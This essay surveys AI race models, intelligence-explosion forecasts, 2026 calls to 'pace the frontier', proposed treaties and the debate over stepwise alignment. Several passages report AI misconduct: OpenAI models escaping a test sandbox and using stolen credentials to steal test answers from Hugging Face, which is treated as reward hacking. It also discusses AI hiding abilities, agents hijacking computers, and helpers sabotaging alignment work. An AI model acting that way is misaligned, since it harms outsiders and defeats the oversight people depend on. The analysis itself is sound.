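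Many sociologists and historians of technology reject technological determinism. When they study an invention closely, they find people with competing ideas and many dead ends. Some argue that talk of AI's inevitable arrival discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, depending on the scale. Individual decisions explain much about how the bicycle got its shape, but not why transport keeps getting faster over the centuries. He also thinks that people who underestimate competitive pressure will waste effort where the system is hardest to change.

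The Japanese case shows how a useful technology spreads once somebody has it, but not that somebody must invent it. On that question, Dafoe points to the history of AI. Some of the central ideas behind neural networks existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to run the experiments, he argues, somebody is likely to make the breakthrough. A single laboratory that held back at that point would probably delay it very little.

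The argument is also harder to apply to superintelligence, because steamships and cannon worked for the countries that built them, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would leave its builder no better off than anyone else. Selection cannot favour a technology that kills everyone who adopts it, but it can favour each useful system that comes before. A government or company under competitive pressure may not know which system is the first dangerous one.

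People can still influence what happens. Bostrom observes that even if every possible technology will be developed eventually, the order matters, and he recommends speeding up protective technologies while slowing down dangerous ones. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. He supports the idea but warns that it is hard to carry out, because somebody has to find two feasible paths, predict where each would lead, and persuade people with money to take the better one.

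### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the Type-2a problem into a mathematical model. It has these rules:

- There are *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
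- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. The project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which closes the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, but only a quarter of it if μ is 4.

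Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The team also pays a price. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

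*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*)

If μ/(*ne*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*ne*). When μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If μ rises to 4 and *e* stays at 1, the risks fall to 0% and 20%.

The teams do not abandon safety altogether, because a win is worth less when it is more likely to end in disaster. Lower enmity also reduces the risk of disaster. With μ = 1, halving *e* to 0.5 cuts that risk from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

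### Why knowing more can make the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about their capabilities. They expected more teams and more enmity to raise the risk, but they were surprised to find that information raised it too. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
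|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability makes up for weakness by taking risks. With two teams and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, up to the maximum of 1. If the maximum capability, μ, is 1, even the strongest possible team chooses 0.5, the same level it would have chosen without knowing its own capability, and every weaker team chooses less.

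When every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the top two teams. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its safety until the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking, which happens at *s* = Δ/*e*. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can keep a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. If the two teams are almost equal in capability, they give up almost all their precautions.

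When μ and enmity are both low, the risk can be lower if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own, so secrecy is not always best. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

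Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues note that they left out differences in enmity between teams, partial knowledge of capabilities, and the way a real race would unfold gradually. Teams in the model also can't withdraw, inspect one another or punish a rival that cuts corners. One of them always builds the AI, so the model shows how careful teams would be during a race but not whether they could agree to stop.

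The most extreme results also depend on teams hating losing as much as they hate disaster. A company that would merely lose money if its competitor succeeded should have a much lower *e*. If *e* were 0.1 and μ were 1, ten teams could race without knowing their capabilities and all choose complete safety. In this model, making a disaster worse, with all else equal, also lowers *e* and makes the teams more careful, because losing to a rival then seems less bad by comparison.

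### How a shared danger can drop out of the decision

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite result. Tan, a finance researcher, considers two rivals that are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means AI that can do every human cognitive task at superhuman speed. One becomes the leader by deploying first, and the other becomes the follower. The AI is aligned with probability π, in which case it is worth *V*. If it is misaligned, each side suffers a loss of *D*. Deployment costs the leader *I*, and the follower receives a share *S* of any benefits. The expected payoffs are:

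leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so it cancels out when the rival compares the two.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 50% chance of being aligned and costs the leader 10 to deploy. If it is aligned, the leader gains 60 and the follower gains nothing. If it is not, each side loses 100. The leader's expected payoff is 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and the follower's is −50. Both would be better off with no deployment and a payoff of zero, but each would still rather lead than follow. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the payoffs would be −480 and −500, so leading would still be better by 20.

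Tan derives two thresholds from these payoffs. The rivals will deploy as soon as *V* exceeds the first, and deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when *V* exceeds the second:

preemption threshold = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π]

survival threshold = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π]

In the example, the two thresholds are 20 and 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region" because a rational leader deploys there even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the catastrophe becomes ten times worse, the first threshold stays at 20 and the second rises to 1,020, so the greater danger widens the region without deterring anyone from deploying.

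The two models give different results because they differ in what a team can control. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level, so it can make a disaster less likely by being careful. In Tan's basic model, the chance of misalignment is the same whoever deploys, so a side that holds back only leaves the decision to its rival.

Nuclear deterrence also differs because both sides survive if neither launches, so waiting is worth roughly zero instead of −50. The catastrophe then counts only against striking first, and the threshold for a strike rises as the expected destruction grows. Tan's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, or that both sides did more safety research first, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. In other models, which start before the race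 is under way, self-interest can sustain restraint.

Tan also assumes at first that both sides are equally likely to build an aligned system, then lets each side believe that its own would be safer. This belief adds a "saviour premium" to the reward for going first, equal to *D* times the perceived difference in safety. In the example, a developer that gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival 40% gains an extra 10 points by leading. That is enough to cover the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even an AI with no commercial value. Because the premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, the developers that most fear a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to hurry. By the same formula, a developer that trusts its rival to be more careful would have a reason to hold back.

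The result also requires that the prize go almost entirely to the winner. If the two sides shared the benefits equally, neither would gain by leading, and the suicide region would disappear. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize and imposing a financial penalty only on developers that deploy without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the penalty would have to be twice the catastrophic loss to each side, and admits that nobody could post that much money. A smaller penalty would still narrow the region.

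Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to change these payoffs, but his equations don't support so strong a conclusion. Such a disaster might convince both sides that a failure would be harmful and also that their systems were less likely to be aligned. If their estimate of π fell from 50% to 10%, the preemption threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 100.

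He places the current contest between the United States and China inside the suicide region, but he does not estimate any of the quantities that would put it there. He relies instead on how the participants behave. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies kept building more capable systems. This fits his model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that each of them thinks the risk is small enough to be worth taking.

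It is also uncertain whether the rival would deploy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the idea of a race took hold in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. But Rendall et al. judge that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If this is right, American leaders could cause the race they fear by preparing for it.

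This objection applies to states more than to companies, since American developers do compete with one another. The United States could restrain them by law without waiting for a treaty. But as Rendall and colleagues note, the Trump administration has promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win the race with China.

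## The argument that institutions need more time, and the agreements proposed to gain it

Rivals that wanted to stop racing would still need time to negotiate, pass laws and train inspectors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the rivals may not get that time, because AI will speed up technology far more than it speeds up the people and institutions that have to respond.

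They forecast that AI will bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They base this on the amount of research the world does. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could contribute as much, grows far faster. In early 2025 they estimated that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and that the computing hardware available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Developers could therefore run about 25 times (10 × 2.5) as many equally capable models each year.

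The faster growth of AI research makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the world's research. But suppose AI and human researchers contribute one unit each, and both trends continue. A year later, AI contributes 25 units and humans about 1.05, so the total has risen from 2 units to about 26. At 5% a year, human research alone would need more than fifty years to grow thirteenfold.

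MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more research effort to bring the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where researchers have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. They also expect the trends in AI to slow. Training runs could grow roughly 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as the supply of electricity, and better algorithms might contribute another 1,000-fold. Together, these gains would average about 5-fold a year over a decade, compared with more than 10-fold a year up to 2025. Their forecast could still hold after a slowdown of that size, but not if progress stalls before AI systems can do the work of human researchers.

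### What a tenfold speed-up would do to decisions

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

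The danger comes from some things speeding up while others don't. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But people can't learn or deliberate ten times faster, and many institutions follow fixed timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advanced at its usual rate but everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

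Governments took nine years, from 1973 to 1982, to negotiate the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets out states' rights over the oceans and the seabed. It entered into force twelve years later, in 1994, because sixty states had to ratify it first. At ten times the usual pace of technical change, 90 years' worth of progress would occur during the negotiations, roughly as much as occurred between 1892, before the first aeroplane, and the early years of the space shuttle. Another 120 years' worth would occur before the treaty took effect. If the acceleration began with the negotiations and lasted only a decade, it would be nearly over when the treaty was signed and would have ended eleven years before the treaty entered into force. To keep up with technology as well as they did in the 1970s, governments would have to finish negotiating in about eleven months and bring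 the treaty into force in another fourteen.

The Law of the Sea was slow to negotiate because more than 150 states were bargaining over almost every use of the ocean. A few powerful states can settle a narrower question faster. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the text of a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks, though they had been discussing a ban for years.

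Acting early has its own problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows what its effects will be. In the early twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time the effects are clear, companies and ways of life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A fast takeoff would make this dilemma worse by shortening the period in which people know enough to act and still can. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later, but this advice is hard to follow if the worst failure of superintelligence is final.

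### Why some remedies work only in advance

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to raise a series of decisions that will be hard to reverse, many of them within the same few years. People in control of a superintelligence might use it to seize power. New weapons might include engineered pathogens and drone swarms. Governments would have to decide what rights to give digital minds and who may claim resources in space. AI could also improve or distort the way a society reasons about all of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore disagree with the many people who expect superintelligence and think everything depends on alignment. Those people believe that humanity loses control for good if developers fail at alignment, and that the AI solves the remaining problems if they succeed.

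An aligned superintelligence might handle some of these problems, but others will arrive before one exists, and some remedies work only if people adopt them beforehand. An agreement to share power is the clearest case, because it can serve as insurance only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the winner gains 100. An agreement to split the gains guarantees each country 50. Once one country has won, sharing means giving up 50, and nobody may be strong enough to make it keep its promise. So a way to enforce the agreement must also be in place before anybody wins. One way, which MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, is to spread data centres and chip production across several democratic countries so that no single group controls them all.

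MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to build AI tools for negotiation and decision-making early enough to use them when the important choices arrive. Such tools might speed institutions up considerably, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human brains and institutional timetables to still limit how fast institutions can act, even with superintelligent advisers.

### How the developers came to ask for more time

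In 2026 the leading developers began to make a similar argument about their own work. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn that AI systems could become able to design and train their own successors before most institutions are ready. They would like the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development so that society and alignment research can keep up.

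Fortune (2026) reported this as Anthropic "urging an industrywide pause", but the text is more conditional: Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what starts and ends a pause, and who decides. Favaro and Clark note that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly carried on could take the lead. A single company could pause immediately, but they think this would mostly change which developer is ahead.

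The same text qualifies the argument about mismatched speeds. Even with more intelligence, researchers cannot see what a drug does over decades of use without waiting, and a country cannot hold an election before its constitution allows it. Favaro and Clark expect bottlenecks like these to set the pace of change for most people, even if research inside the laboratory runs as fast as its computers allow. This would give governments longer to deal with AI's effects on jobs and industry. It would help much less with dangers that arise inside the laboratory, such as losing control of a system during its development.

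An incident of that kind became public in July. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and got onto the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and stole the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

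On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The signatories wrote that society may need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down now or set a date or threshold for doing so later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to choose one when the time came.

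The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These figures show strong support among senior researchers but are little evidence of what other employees think.

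Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapse was 2–20% or above 90%, somebody would close it immediately. The letter instead opens by saying that AI could create a much better future, though this "is not guaranteed". Mowshowitz would have preferred a stronger opening but defends the vagueness because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when to act. For the same reason, a signature doesn't show what would persuade the signer to support an actual slowdown.

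Two of the most senior signatories were more specific in September. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they answer, to catch misaligned aims. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until developers share common safety standards, and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

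In the same essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he is not recommending a great acceleration as the right choice for the whole research community. He is describing a coordination problem in which his own company takes part.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal together by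 attacking outsiders. He feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of these steps means halting model training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but it proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help.

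Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because AI models were then too weak to deceive anyone or cheat in ways that researchers could learn from. Studying them for signs of future misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more valuable now. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a list of uses for that time, including better interpretability, practice for outside auditors, and investigations of individual incidents. Amodei's timing faces Collingridge's dilemma, because waiting until AI is dangerous enough to study gives researchers better evidence but leaves governments less time to build the means of slowing down.

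### Whether pacing protects the companies that ask for it

Some critics see these appeals as a way for the leading companies to protect their position. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June text.

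Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, makes a more careful version of the charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time, and that Anthropic's leaders could revise the proposals whenever they got in the company's way. He would rather have regulators enforce rules and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

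Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because governments require it. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the AI company's own employees earn, Karpf expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, he expects the money to come from funders with a stake in the company. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

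Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer who signed the July letter, responds to the charge about motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He writes that everyone he knows who signed the letter is sincere, and he suspects that critics look for ulterior motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. This fairly answers the accusation of hype, but a sincere proposal can still favour the company that makes it.

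Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the kind of limit. If no company may develop AI above a fixed level of capability, the others can catch up while the leader waits. If every company must instead slow its progress by the same proportion, the leader stays in front. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that he has the second kind in mind, so Karpf's suspicion is reasonable on this point.

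Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less accurate. In his September essay, Amodei calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier developers, and in his November essay he proposes legislation. Pachocki also wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards. But until a law requires evaluators, Karpf's objection to them stands, because a company that admits them voluntarily can also send them away.

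### Three ways to gain time

The 2026 statements mostly ask for tools that would make a later slowdown possible. Two other proposals describe what an agreement would do. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. AI Futures' *AI 2040* (2026), by Kokotajlo and five co-authors, sets out "Plan A", in which companies in many countries continue towards superintelligence slowly and in public.

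| | Tools for pacing later | MIRI's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The US government to start the work; rival developers and states before anyone can use the tools | The United States and China first, then nearly all other states | The United States and China, with other countries joining in enforcement |
| What it forbids | Nothing yet | Large training runs, research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and large groups of unmonitored chips | Secret AI research, and progress faster than the deal allows |
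| When it ends | No date; each future slowdown would need its own | When superintelligence can be built safely, possibly after decades | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario |
| Weaknesses its authors admit | The tools don't exist, and cheating would be tempting and easy to hide | Lost benefits, some risk of authoritarian abuse, leaked secrets, economic costs, and too little political will | The authors don't expect governments to adopt it, and its effects are very hard to predict |

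Pacing tools require the least from governments, which explains why rival companies could support them. They also postpone the hardest decisions. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly as control over when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified capability level. AI Futures also claims that the US government could already impose this on American companies with little preparation. One reader replied that no law gives the government that power.

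#### How the MIRI treaty would work

Scher and colleagues begin with the two leading countries, the United States and China, but argue that a halt must eventually cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

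The treaty measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, called FLOP. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. The ban would have applied to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing AI systems.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. The chip limit would therefore make a banned training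 run slow to carry out in secret, but inspectors would need other evidence to catch smaller runs that lacked approval.

Chip limits become less effective as algorithms improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the treaty's limit would achieve as much as a run using 243 times as much computation does today (3⁵). The treaty therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the other rules harder to verify. Inspectors would check compliance with this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. States that refused to cooperate could face sanctions, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt their projects.

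Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous system, so they chose a cautious limit that the parties could later change. They propose an executive council with only the United States and China as its first members, because a treaty is easier to amend when few states have to consent. This addresses one cause of the delays in the Law of the Sea, but it gives all other countries less say over rules that also bind them.

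They judged that the treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but warned that more capable AI could weaken it. That risk has grown, because the treaty aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and by December 2026 AI systems were already doing a growing share of that research. If existing systems remained in use, inspectors would have to monitor their research as well as the work of human scientists.

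#### How Plan A would work

Plan A, by contrast, rejects secrecy, because AI Futures fear that a small group, or even one person, could control the world's only superintelligences for some months, even if alignment succeeded. In their scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments can then see what everybody is doing and limit how fast the companies scale up together. Plan A also includes what AI Futures call "mutually assured compute destruction", which adapts the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction by making computing hardware the target.

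Publishing all research would remove much of the advantage a developer gains from secrecy and make it harder for one company to pull ahead unnoticed. But it would also spread the knowledge that the MIRI treaty is meant to restrict. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, teams take the fewest precautions when everybody's capability is public and the top two are almost equal. Plan A deliberately creates both conditions. This may not matter while the deal holds, because the companies cannot win by taking fewer precautions. If the deal collapsed, they would resume the race from almost level positions and with full knowledge of one another's methods.

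AI Futures devote separate supplements to covert AI projects and the decline of the deal, two ways Plan A could fail. They wrote the plan as a detailed story because they think most AI policies look less convincing once somebody tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. They compare the difficulty of predicting Plan A's effects to that of planning for a third world war, but with even less past experience to draw on. They also expect AI companies to build smarter-than-human systems within 1 to 10 years, so a deal in 2029 could come too late. In the story, the plan succeeds, but governments adopt it "only in the nick of time".

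## The view that societies can adapt step by step

Some people accept that superintelligence may be close but reject the claim that humanity has only one try. They expect a series of gradually stronger systems, each of which people can correct before they build the next. Others who reject it think AI will transform the world only as fast as organisations and laws adapt to it, and that this will take decades however quickly laboratories improve the technology.

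### Correcting each system before the next

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, is an early statement of the stepwise view. Christiano agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that alignment must work on the first critical try. He thinks AI could go from having large effects to making the world unrecognisable within years, possibly months. But he thinks researchers can learn a lot before then, because they can already build small models of alignment failures and can study AI deception in advance.

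Christiano also expects the steps to be small. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it can win. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and that this training would weed out systems that held back. In his view, before any AI can design molecular machines, an earlier one will have done something slightly less impressive. He expects self-improvement to be gradual too, with AI doing research much as people do and slowly getting better at it. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

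The philosopher William MacAskill, co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, took up this argument in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, an online discussion whose title uses a slang word for an intelligence explosion, quotes the review at length. MacAskill complains that the book jumps from current models straight to superintelligence and skips the period in between, when people would have vast amounts of AI labour to help them. He pictures that period as a chain:

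1. People align or control an AI that is slightly below human level.
2. People and that AI together align or control one at about human level.
3. People and both of those AIs do the same for a somewhat stronger one, and so on.

On this view, nobody ever has to align a superintelligence using only today's knowledge and abilities, because the helpers at each step are almost as capable as the system they are helping to secure.

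Each link in the chain relies on the usual way of making a technology safer, which is to release it, see what goes wrong and fix it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that this already works for AI. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment. OpenAI released the models, observed the problems and patched them in later versions.

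They also reject the sharp line between "before" and "after" that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. They write that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a simple tool, but cannot easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can still correct them.

The comparison with Microsoft does show that power comes in degrees. But Microsoft consists of people, who can resign, testify against it or go to prison, and it thinks no faster than the courts and competitors that restrain it. An AI system with the same amount of power might have none of these weaknesses. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is similarly limited, since all of those systems were too weak for any failure to be final. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people can correct failures in systems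 that weak.

Barnett and colleagues would answer that this makes the theory impossible to test. If it predicts nothing about weaker systems, no observation made in time to matter could count against it. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might intend to poison everybody, but believing this without specific evidence would be unreasonable.

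This demand for evidence is fair, though people know far more about the motives of colleagues than about those of AI systems. Barnett and colleagues do expect some trouble, such as reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were stealing the answers to a test, which fits this milder prediction better than a plot against humanity. The break-in also showed that reward hacking can do serious damage to outsiders.

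### Whether practice on weaker systems is enough

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accepts that a long period with weaker AI would help, and he supports rules to slow development. But in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to another critical review of the book, he denies that such a period would give humanity more than one try. People could practise on related and probably easier problems, but he argues that their alignment work would still have to apply to the more capable AI that came later.

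Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, illustrates the point with a general whose ruler gives him only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the general's loyalty while he is weak is little evidence of what he will do once he could win a coup. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger adds that MIRI considers work on current systems insufficient but does not call it irrelevant. He thinks a gradual takeoff improves humanity's chances about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

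MacAskill answered him in the comments. He asked how anyone could be so confident that the work will fall short, if the dispute is over whether it is sufficient. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, which he considers high, and recommended trying many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He rejects the idea that a worldwide halt is the only measure that makes a meaningful difference.

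The example of the general leaves out the chances to intervene that a gradual build-up provides. A ruler who hands over soldiers one at a time can stop at any point, appoint a second general or keep the ammunition elsewhere. But a ruler who fears that a neighbour's army is growing just as fast may not take these steps, even after seeing signs of disloyalty.

The length of each step is also uncertain. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will take place in one year. A stage that now lasts a year would then last between about ten weeks and four months. He gives a much larger intelligence explosion a 10–20% probability. Christiano was never certain that the steps would be small. According to Bensinger, he gave a sudden takeoff a 30% chance in 2018, and said in 2022 that he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet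 with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he went on to lose.

### Whether people could check the help they get

The chain also depends on AI systems that do alignment research, and people would want their help most with problems they cannot solve themselves. Bensinger expects such helpers to fail in one of four ways:

- They admit that they are stumped too.
- They realise that helping is against their interests, so they hold back or sabotage the work.
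- They are confidently wrong, and people follow them.
- They make no progress, and everyone can see it.

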